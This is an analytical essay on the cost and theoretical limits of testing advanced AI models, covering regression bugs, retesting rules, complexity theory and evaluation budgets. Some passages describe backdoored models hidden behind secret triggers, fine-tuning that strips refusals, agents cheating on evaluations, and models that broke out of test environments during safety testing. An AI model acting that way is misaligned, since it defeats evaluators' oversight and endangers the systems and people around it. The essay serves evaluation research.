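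In spring 2026, three more changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worse for users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one that was meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so the agent kept losing its record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide the bug, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

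Another change added an instruction for the agent to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task required more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. The engineers removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

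A small evaluation can easily miss a loss of that size. If accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, a tester who gives each version a separate random sample of tasks needs nearly 3,000 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces that number, but only if the tasks test the ability that has declined.

In the third change, Anthropic reduced the agent's default reasoning effort and accepted a slight loss of intelligence because its tests showed much faster responses. Users disliked the result, and the company reversed the decision after about a month. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic had misjudged how much it mattered to users.

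### When rules require new tests

Like Europe's GAMAB principle for transport, some other rules compare a new product with an existing one. Under the "510(k)" procedure of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer can get a new medical device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much such a judgment is worth before anyone tests the new system. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is p, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as good as the old one if the assessor is right and fails every time if the assessor is wrong:

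expected new failure probability ≤ c · p + (1 − c)

With p at 10^-6 and c at 99%, the result is about 1%, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. A few successful tests would rule out a system that always fails, so this extreme case would soon stop applying. But judging an update to be "no worse" is not enough on its own to show that the updated system still has a very low failure rate.

Evidence from before a change can still replace some new tests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives a driving example in which it does so up to a limit, but the calculation covers only a change in the car's surroundings while the software stays the same. Extending it to software updates remains future work.

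For medical devices that use AI, the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain a heart monitor on data from more hospitals, as long as the new version passed the tests in the plan. The FDA approves the test method in advance instead of reviewing each result.

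The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For an opaque model, the provider may have to rerun many of the tests just to find out whether compliance is affected.

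Self-driving cars are covered by general rules on vehicle software. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, a carmaker must assess whether an update affects any approved system and seek further approval if it does. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no federal agency approves each software release beforehand.

AI developers have used much coarser triggers for retesting dangerous capabilities. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements. These thresholds were meant to catch large gains in ability. Adding a line to a model's instructions uses no training compute, so it would not reach the compute threshold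 even if it greatly changed the model's behaviour.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* sets more specific triggers for retesting by companies that build on a language model. It recommends rerunning a fixed set of regression tests whenever the provider, model version, prompt template or search method changes, or after a major update to the documents the system uses. Even these triggers would miss a routing fault like Anthropic's, so companies also need to run some tests on a schedule.

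### Testing a system that builds its successor

After k updates, the p + d bound becomes p + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k, so 50 updates that each change 2% of behaviour raise it to at least 100%, which is no limit at all. Comparing the latest version with the first can give a tighter bound, because several updates may have changed the same answers.

An AI system that improved itself could quickly go through a series of new versions. Critics of exhaustive testing argue that it fails here even in principle, because what matters most about version N + 1 is its ability to build a good version N + 2. Testing that ability means building and testing N + 2, but N + 2 is good only if it can build a good N + 3, and so on without end.

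The usual reply is that abilities are correlated, so testers don't need to follow the whole chain of versions. Version N can give version N + 1 difficult programming tasks unrelated to self-improvement, as long as N can check the answers. If N + 1 writes programs that meet exact specifications more reliably than N does, it will probably also be better at writing its successor. Employers make the same kind of prediction when they hire an engineer based on earlier projects.

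This reply is persuasive for programming skill, which testers can measure in many ways. It is weaker for safeguards, because the fine-tuning experiments showed that a model can keep its abilities while losing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. So the fact that N + 1 writes good programs is little evidence that it will preserve those refusals in N + 2. Testers could check the refusals again in each generation and return to the previous version if they find a problem, but this works only while they can still recognise the problem and undo the damage.

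*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates claims that need different evidence. To show that one update is safe, testers compare the system before and after it. To show that a successor is safe, they must also show that it inherits and uses the change, and that people can still intervene effectively. To support a claim about a better method of improvement, they must watch the new method at work and check that oversight still works for the updates it produces. This requires at least one more round of testing, but not an endless series.

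Statisticians have also begun to design rules for accepting a long series of updates. *SGM* (2025) describes a procedure that finalizes the proposed version before comparing it with the current one on fresh tasks. Fresh tasks matter because a developer who learns whether each version passed can gradually tailor later versions to the test. Renggli and colleagues calculated how many labelled examples are needed to test 32 versions on the same set and measure accuracy within one percentage point at 99.99% reliability. They needed about 63,000 if the developer never saw the results, and about 157,000 if the developer saw each result immediately.

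*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) derives lower limits on the progress of an agent that reuses its benchmark in this way. One method adds up cautious estimates of the gain from each accepted update. Another compares the current agent directly with the original, which can give a much tighter limit after several updates because it needs only one margin for error.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for limiting the expected share of bad updates among those the system accepts. The guarantee holds even if someone uses the results so far to decide when to stop. But it counts all bad updates equally, however much harm they do. With a 5% limit, as many as five of 100 accepted updates could be expected to be bad, and one of those might remove a safeguard that all later versions needed.

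## Whether verification is exponentially hard in theory

The third premise, that the amount of computation needed for complete testing grows exponentially with capability, can mean several things. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. For some properties of a system, every known method of checking takes exponential time in the worst case. For some properties of programs, no method can give the right answer for every program, however long it runs. None of these claims is about capability, and each needs its own proof.

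The number of inputs determines how long it would take to try every one, but there may be a much faster way to check a system. For example, the leap-year function has 4.3 billion possible inputs, but someone who can read its code needs only 400 tests.

### Paths through a program

A branch is a point where a program does one of two things, depending on some condition. A program with one branch has two paths from start to finish, and one with n branches in a row has 2^n. Programmers call this path explosion. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, call it the "path-complexity catastrophe". Their example is a program of 1,000 lines with a branch every ten lines:

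2^(1000/10) = 2^100 ≈ 10^30 paths

At one path per second, testing every path through the 1,000-line program would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner calculate that it would still take about 10,000 times the age of the universe if each test took only as long as light needs to travel one metre. A 1,000-line program is very short by modern standards, and the Linux operating system has at least a million lines.

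A program's structure can contain far more paths than can run. Suppose a program compares a customer's age with 100 different cut-offs, one after another. Its structure has 2^100 paths, but the customer's age fixes the result of every comparison, so only 101 of them can run. In *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs*, Bang, Aydin and Bultan describe a way to count the paths in a program's structure, and they present the count as an upper bound on the number that can run.

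Engineers can also check many cases at once. Symons and Horner report that model checkers, tools that search a system's possible states for violations of a specification, have verified circuits with at least 10^50 states, which is 10^20 times the number of paths in their example.

Symons and Horner doubt that statistics can make up for the untested paths, because nobody can guarantee that a program's errors follow a distribution that statistical theory can describe. This objection doesn't affect the 3/n rule, which assumes nothing about where the faults are in the code, because the randomness comes from how testers draw tests from the operational profile. In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, Angius (2014) replied to an earlier paper by Symons and Horner by comparing untested paths to the ordinary problem of induction, since physicists also infer laws from a limited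 number of observations.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, extend the argument to language models. They conclude that a limited sample of a model's responses cannot guarantee acceptable responses on all future occasions. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out claims about how often a model will fail. Counting paths is also a poor way to describe a language model. The program that runs the model does much the same multiplications and additions whatever the prompt says, so a single prompt can run nearly all of the code, but most of what determines the answer is in the weights.

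### What coNP-completeness means

Suppose a machine has m on/off switches, and a logical formula is true for the settings at which the machine is safe. With three switches, the formula might be "a is on, or b is on, or c is on". Seven of the eight settings make it true, and the machine is unsafe only when all three switches are off. A formula that is true for every setting, such as "a is on or a is off", is called a tautology. The machine is safe at every setting only if its formula is a tautology.

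If the machine is unsafe, a single bad setting proves it, and others can check that setting quickly. There may be no proof that a safe machine is safe much shorter than a list of all 2^m settings. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in coNP. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as m^3.

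A coNP-complete problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time. Every known method for recognising tautologies takes exponential time on some formulas, but nobody has proved that every possible method must. If P equals NP, then every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, and a fast method for tautologies exists. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Even if they do, the time needed to recognise tautologies might grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. One such function is m^(log₂ m), which is about 2 × 10^13 at m = 100, compared with about 10^30 for 2^m.

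The label also applies to a problem as a whole, and many individual cases are easy. For example, the formula "switch 1 is on, or switch 1 is off, or switches 2 to 100 are all on" has 2^100 settings, but the first two parts alone show that it is a tautology. Programs called SAT solvers use structure like this, and engineers routinely run them on formulas with many thousands of variables. The solvers can also get stuck on much smaller formulas, and it is often hard to predict which ones.

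### Yao's theorem

Yao tries to connect this kind of hardness to capable AI. In Yao's definition, an AI architecture has expressiveness EXP(m) if, for any m inputs, it can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, an architecture that could learn any assignment of "cat" and "not cat" to any 20 pictures would have EXP(20).

Yao claims that it is coNP-complete to check whether a system's error, the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely, is at most a tolerance ε, when ε is below about 2^-m and each input sets m true-or-false variables. The proof uses the same idea as the machine with switches. For any formula with m variables, Yao constructs a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. If the formula is a tautology, the error is zero. Otherwise, at least one of the 2^m inputs is unsafe, so the error is at least 2^-m. A method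 that could always tell these two cases apart could therefore recognise every tautology.

This is a standard kind of proof, but it doesn't match Yao's definition. Yao uses m for the number of inputs in the definition and for the number of input bits in the proof. A formula with 20 variables has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, and a system that computes the formula must answer all of them correctly. EXP(20) guarantees only that the architecture can handle any 20 inputs. The mistake is easy to fix by requiring that the architecture can compute any formula with m variables.

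The limit on ε is a more serious problem. Suppose m is 100 and the tolerance is 10^-9, the number associated with aviation. One unsafe input among 2^100 is well within that tolerance, so the system passes whether or not the formula is a tautology, and the proof doesn't work. At this tolerance, the proof works only for m up to 29. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second would try them all in nine minutes.

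Under Yao's theorem, the intractable region shrinks as m grows and eventually excludes any fixed tolerance. This contradicts Yao's claim that a tolerance of 10^-9 falls in the region "for any sufficiently complex system". Yao expects society to demand lower error rates as capability rises, but the tolerance would have to fall exponentially with m to stay in the region.

A defender could instead use the theorem that deciding whether an error rate is exactly 10^-9 or very slightly higher is also hard in the worst case, even for large m. But engineers rarely need to make such a fine distinction. For any m, about 16 billion random tests can distinguish an error rate of 10^-9 from one twice as high, with roughly a one in 20 chance of a mistake either way.

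Yao also claims that verification changes suddenly from manageable to coNP-complete when m reaches ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 (the brackets mean rounding up). The theorem doesn't define n, but it most naturally means the size of the problem. If n is a million, the threshold is 21. Going from 20 bits to 21 increases the number of inputs from about one million to about two million, which only doubles the work of trying them all. If the problem became coNP-complete at that point, trying every input would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, and Yao would have proved that P equals NP.

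### Expressiveness and capability

Even a corrected theorem would have little bearing on capability as users understand it, because Yao assumes without proof that expressiveness rises with capability. A table that stores the answers to a million questions can hold any pattern of answers to them, so it is highly expressive in Yao's sense. It can do nothing else, and a tester could check it by reading a million entries. Expressiveness is also a property of the architecture, which training doesn't change, so a network with random weights has the same m as the finished model, although it can produce only gibberish.

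Yao also assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause catastrophic harm on any possible input. This is the strictest version of the first premise, so a critic who accepts a small failure rate rejects this assumption.

Yao responds to the objection that worst cases may be rare by arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goals would search for edge cases, so its users would effectively always face the worst case. This is a good reason to worry about rare inputs to a particular system. But coNP-completeness is about the hardest systems to verify among all those an architecture could produce, and searching for dangerous inputs does not by itself make a system one of the hardest to verify.

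But someone could deliberately build such a system. Yao describes one that hides its misbehaviour behind a secret cryptographic key, and claims that finding an unsafe input would take exponential effort. As Yao defines it, though, the system misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the problem only about one time in a million. A design that is harder to detect would misbehave only when the input contains a secret 128-bit password. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible passwords, so black-box testing would almost certainly miss the right one. Ordinary users would almost never trigger the misbehaviour either, but anyone who knew the password could trigger it at will.

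Yao calculates that perfectly safe systems make up at most 2^(−2^m) of all possible ones, which is about 10^-308 when m is 10. The calculation assumes that only one pattern of behaviour is safe, and it doesn't show that safe systems are hard to build. For example, only one of the 2^(2^32) possible yes-or-no functions on 32-bit integers identifies leap years correctly, but programmers can write it in one line.

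### Questions that no procedure can settle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program would then run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A yes-or-no problem that no procedure can solve in every case is called undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether it ever deletes a file.

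These theorems rule out a single checker that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is easy to analyse. Developers can also use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and reject every program that gets this result. They will reject some safe programs this way, but the ones they accept will be safe.

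Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A language model with a maximum conversation length and a limit on its output always stops, and it can take part in only finitely many conversations. With unlimited time, a tester could try them all. The obstacle for such a model is therefore the number of conversations, such as the 10^500,000 calculated earlier for conversations of 100,000 tokens. An agent that can write programs and keep adding storage is closer to Turing's idealised machine.

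Yao's paper states that verification is coNP-complete and that it is undecidable. These claims cannot both be true of the same problem, because an exhaustive search will eventually settle any problem in coNP.

Symons and Horner offer their own proof, which doesn't rely on Turing's. Mathematicians call any structure that satisfies a set of rules a "model" of those rules. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that the basic rules of arithmetic have infinitely many different models, including some with extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Symons and Horner argue that verifying a program that does arithmetic requires checking it against every one of these models, which would never end because each check takes some time.

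The argument's weak step is its assumption that every model needs a separate check. A single proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding every pair. Symons and Horner present their result as a limit on an idealised philosophical ambition, and they acknowledge that probably no practising scientist in software verification has that ambition.

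### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a related result about AI systems that answer questions. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

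Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three. Their proof uses an AI system, A, that examines programs and decides whether they stop on every input. They construct a program, G, which receives a program P and a record of A examining P. G checks that the record is a possible run of A and that it ends with A concluding that P stops on every input. If either check fails, G stops. Otherwise, G runs P on the same input that G received and returns something different from P's output.

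If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only after A has verified that P stops. But A can never verify that G stops. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that result as input. G would then run itself on the same input and return something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A must return "don't know" for G, even though anyone who assumes that A is accurate has a short proof that G stops.

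People have an advantage over A in this example because they assume that A is accurate. Without that assumption, they can prove only that G stops if A is accurate, and the theorem doesn't prevent A from proving that too. If people are only 99.9% confident in A, they can be about 99.9% confident that G stops, but they no longer have an unconditional proof. The strict definition of human-level reasoning then doesn't require A to solve the problem.

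Relaxing the accuracy requirement doesn't always help. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that can give an answer with some probability, as long as that probability is within 0.25 of the true one for every program. If the system itself always stops, there is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but about which the system always answers "don't know". Because this version still requires the system to be nearly right about every program, it doesn't apply to a system that is usually right but makes occasional large mistakes.

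The result is weakest when human-level reasoning means doing as well as people on nearly all the problems they meet in practice. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A developer can train a new version of A to recognise G, but that version will fail on another program constructed from it.

One of their other theorems does prove that some checks take exponential time, without assuming that P and NP differ. For any time limit T, they construct a program that doesn't stop within T steps. Anyone who trusts the system has a short proof of this, but the system itself must run for almost T steps before it can answer. T can be very large but short to write down, since 2^100 takes only 101 binary digits. The time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the question. The theorem again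 depends on a program that refers to the system examining it, so it doesn't show that questions about a medical chatbot take as long.

A system can be trustworthy, as defined here, even though all of these theorems apply to it. For example, a code checker that is never wrong but returns "don't know" for G may be very useful, and programmers can justifiably rely on it.

### Unlimited prompts and functions

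Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American that the number of functions ChatGPT could learn is effectively infinite, because users could give it "an uncountably large number" of prompts. Arvan compares language models with chess, which has at least 10^111 possible moves in total.

Neither the possible prompts nor the possible functions are literally uncountable. An uncountable set, such as the real numbers, is too large to put in a list, even an infinite one. Prompts are strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so someone could list them in order of length, and a maximum length makes the list finite. The number of functions the network can compute is also finite, because its parameters have a finite number of possible settings. Arvan estimates that ChatGPT has 1.75 trillion parameters. If each takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(28 trillion) settings, which is still far too many to test.

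Arvan's main argument, that a harmful rule can fit every test result so far, does not depend on these numbers. It would apply even to a model with only two possible prompts, if the model's behaviour could also depend on the date. It also applies to people, bridges and the law of gravity. It therefore doesn't show that testing becomes harder as capability grows.

The argument also doesn't show how likely a harmful rule is. Arvan concludes that if models were misaligned, we would probably find out only after they had hidden it long enough to cause harm. But the existence of infinitely many harmful rules would not make any of them probable, just as infinitely many possible laws of gravity that change next Tuesday give nobody a reason to expect the change. To estimate the probability, researchers need evidence about what training tends to produce. The fine-tuned model that wrote insecure code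 only after a certain phrase is worrying evidence that training can produce such hidden conditions, at least when experimenters intend it.

Arvan's argument is stronger for situations that tests cannot reproduce. No language model has had power over humanity, so testers can only simulate such a situation. If a model behaves differently when the power is real, even exhaustive testing in the simulation would not reveal it, because the tests are unrepresentative.

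Arvan recommends controlling AI the way societies control people, with police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad. But a government that uses these methods also has to infer from limited experience that they work.

### When a few dozen tests can replace billions

Many faults in conventional software depend on only a few conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program that fails only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, regardless of its other inputs. A tester who tries every pair of conditions will find this fault without trying every combination of all the inputs.

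In a NASA application that NIST studied, a single value triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of no more than two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of no more than three for 98%. Across several kinds of software, no failure involved more than six values. Testing only pairs of values may miss 10% to 40% or more of the bugs, so Kuhn and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for critical software.

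Testers use a covering array, which is a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen number of factors. SBA Research (2019) works through the case of ten on/off switches. There are 120 ways to choose three of them, and each group of three has eight possible settings:

120 × 8 = 960 combinations

Each test sets all ten switches, so it covers one setting of every group, or 120 combinations. Covering all 960 combinations therefore takes at least eight tests, and a covering array does it in 13. Trying every setting of the ten switches would take 1,024.

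The advantage grows quickly with the number of switches. Kuhn gives the example of a system with 34 switches, which has 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible settings. If no failure involves more than three switches, 33 tests are enough to expose every fault, and 85 are enough if failures can involve four.

A short calculation shows why the number of tests grows so slowly. A random test has a one in eight chance of including any particular setting of three switches, so N random tests all miss it with probability (7/8)^N. With k switches, the expected number of missed combinations is:

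8 × k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 × (7/8)^N

If this is below 1, at least one set of N tests must miss nothing. The N needed for this grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k.

| Switches | Possible settings | Tests that are always enough | Tests in the published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 52 | 13 |
| 34 | 17 billion | 81 | 33 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 158 | |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | 313 | |

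This shows that an exponential number of inputs does not always require an exponential number of tests. But the number of tests does grow exponentially with the number of factors that interact to cause a failure. In another of Kuhn's examples, a pizza order form allows 184,320 orders. Covering all pairs of choices takes 32 tests, covering all groups of four takes 570, and covering all groups of six takes 8,330.

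Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, report that combinatorial testing can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls covering all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but warns that this cannot guarantee finding every defect. The supporting data come largely from failures that people noticed, and a fault that needs 20 conditions at once would occur so rarely that it might never be recorded.

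The condition is much harder to meet for language models. If each token in a 100-token prompt is a factor, each factor has 100,000 possible values instead of two. Covering every pair of values for two positions takes 10^10 tests, and covering three positions takes 10^15. Failures can also depend on many words together, since a request may be dangerous only because of what several sentences imply together. Spelda and Stritecky describe automated attacks that make a model answer a forbidden request by adding a specially chosen string of text to it. A tester who covered every combination of six tokens could easily miss a string that works only as a whole.

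A tester could choose broader factors, such as the language of the request, its subject, the length of the conversation and the tools available to the model. With ten factors of four values each, covering every combination of values for each group of three factors takes at least 64 tests, compared with about a million to cover every combination of all ten. But each combination includes an enormous number of prompts. In *Brittlebench*, models often answered one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, so one good answer to a medical question in Spanish is weak evidence about the next. The tester would need to try many prompts for each combination to estimate its failure rate, as in ordinary random testing.

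## What testing advanced AI costs in practice

Nobody tests an AI model on every input, so theorems about the worst case do not determine what testers actually spend. The money for a set of tests that a model runs n times divides roughly like this:

total cost = building the tests + human baselines + n × (computation per run + grading per run)

Testers pay once for the tests and for human baselines, which measure how people do on the same tasks. They can reuse both for later models until the tests become too easy. They pay for computation and grading on every run. Time is a separate constraint, because even a well-funded tester may have only a few days before a model's release.

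### Building a test and running it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs hacking tests on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, so all 12 cost about $2,000, probably far less than the five months of skilled work cost.

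Twelve runs were enough because AISI wanted to know whether the model could break in at all, and one success proves that it can. Showing that a model almost never does something takes thousands of runs.

Testers have to pay to build a new test whenever models outgrow the old one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's chief executive still expected it to last much longer than it did. The range can still separate stronger models from weaker ones, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it can't show which of two models that always succeed is the better hacker.

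Some test materials are expensive too. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, EquiStamp's chief executive says that information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid for the same flaws. At that price, information about twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the models.

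Testers also have to keep the model inside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. An agent also acted without authorisation in a routine AISI hacking evaluation, and AISI tightened the security of its test environment that autumn.

### Tasks that grow tenfold in a year

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. If that rate continues for a year, horizons will grow by a factor of:

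2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

Tests therefore have to become about ten times longer each year to keep pace with the models. METR gets most of its human completion times by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table shows what one such attempt would cost at an assumed $100 an hour.

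| | November 2026 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 27 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Full-time work for one person | 3.4 days | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| Cost of one attempt | $2,700 | $27,000 | $270,000 |

The cost rises exponentially over the years, but only in proportion to the length of the task. The time required may become a bigger problem than the cost, because a person who started the 2,700-hour task would still be working on it after models' horizons had doubled four more times.

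To save resources, testers already limit their use of long tasks, which makes their measurements less reliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it has since added longer ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people.

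AISI had the same trouble in its collection of smaller hacking tasks. Only six of these would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human baselines for those six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Poor human baselines distort METR's time horizons more than they distort the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, that could also affect the doubling time.

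### Why cheaper AI does not make the newest AI cheap to test

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling even faster than tasks are growing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

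METR's rate describes the hardest work the best models can do, while the 13-fold fall in the cost of computation is for work that some model could already do. Someone who wants a 75% score can switch to whichever model is cheapest, but a tester who has to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra must pay for as many tokens as it uses. The two rates therefore can't be combined to conclude that a run will cost about 23% less each year because tasks become ten times longer and computation 13 times cheaper.

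In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved in a year, while the price of the same model fell by only about 10%. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the drop in price per token.

Estimates of how fast prices fall for a fixed level of AI performance vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. These rates don't apply to the cost of paying people to build tests, attempt the tasks and check the results.

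### Pricing thousands of long runs

Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent almost never does something forbidden during a task as long as the Zero Energy attack. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure probability of at most one in 1,000, and three million support at most one in a million. The table shows the cost of these runs, based on AISI's median cost per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose median run cost $429.

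| Runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Time for GPT-6.2 Astra, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $2,000 | $5,100 | 8 days |
| 3,000 | $504,000 | $1.3 million | 5.3 years |
| 3 million | $504 million | $1.3 billion | 5,300 years |

These figures only illustrate what long agent tests can cost. The total would depend on the mean cost of a run, which may be higher than the median, and the price comes from one hacking task with the model's safeguards off. The table also leaves out the cost of grading. Still, a leading AI developer can afford half a million dollars but would find it hard to justify spending half a billion to test one claim about one version of a model.

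Short tests cost far less. At 0.04 cents a question, three million exam questions would cost $1,200, and three billion would cost $1.2 million. The same claim needs as many tests whether they are exam questions or agent runs, but each agent run here costs 420,000 times as much as an exam question.

METR's standard evaluation is closer in size to the 3,000-run example, with about 1,000 runs and six attempts at each task. METR says that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, instead of half the time, would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. METR does not give a price for an evaluation, and no large testing programme seems to have published its total cost. The public evidence on budgets is therefore mostly prices for single runs and testers' own accounts.

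### Days instead of weeks

METR's 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because METR has to set up access to the model, choose a scaffold, restart runs when equipment or tasks break, and check for cheating.

Testers may not get that long. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they had much less time with models before release than they used to, sometimes days instead of weeks. They also said that the computing bills for some benchmarks were becoming prohibitive, and that they had to share a single, usage-limited connection to the model with other testers. Suppose a tester has three days and can run 20 agents at once. At 15.4 hours per run, that allows about 93 runs. Even if none of them fails, they only support the claim that the failure probability is below about 3%. More money would not help unless the developer also granted more access.

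These limits are partly institutional. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outside testers access to unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan attributed the short testing periods, restricted access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also describes limits in current testing systems and in how the United States governs emerging risks. A law guaranteeing testers a month with each model would give them more time but would not make the tests cheaper.

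Testing before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or a company's internal tests. Testing several versions during training would catch such problems earlier, but testers would have to pay for a new set of runs for each version.

### Letting AI do the testing

AI can already do much of the routine work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several people then check the flagged runs. If a person needs half an hour to read the record of a long run, reading 3,000 records would take 1,500 hours. If a model flags 2% of them, people have to read only 60, which would take 30 hours.

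How much human work a grading model saves depends on how many failures it misses, and measuring that also takes human work. By the rule of three, the model has to catch all of about 30 known failures before testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 10% of failures. When failures are rare, testers may have to plant them, and planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

Grading by a fixed program can also miss problems, because an agent's code can pass every automatic check and still be code a programmer would refuse to use. Such grading can make a capability test overstate what the agent can do and a reliability test miss failures. METR found that agents' measured performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

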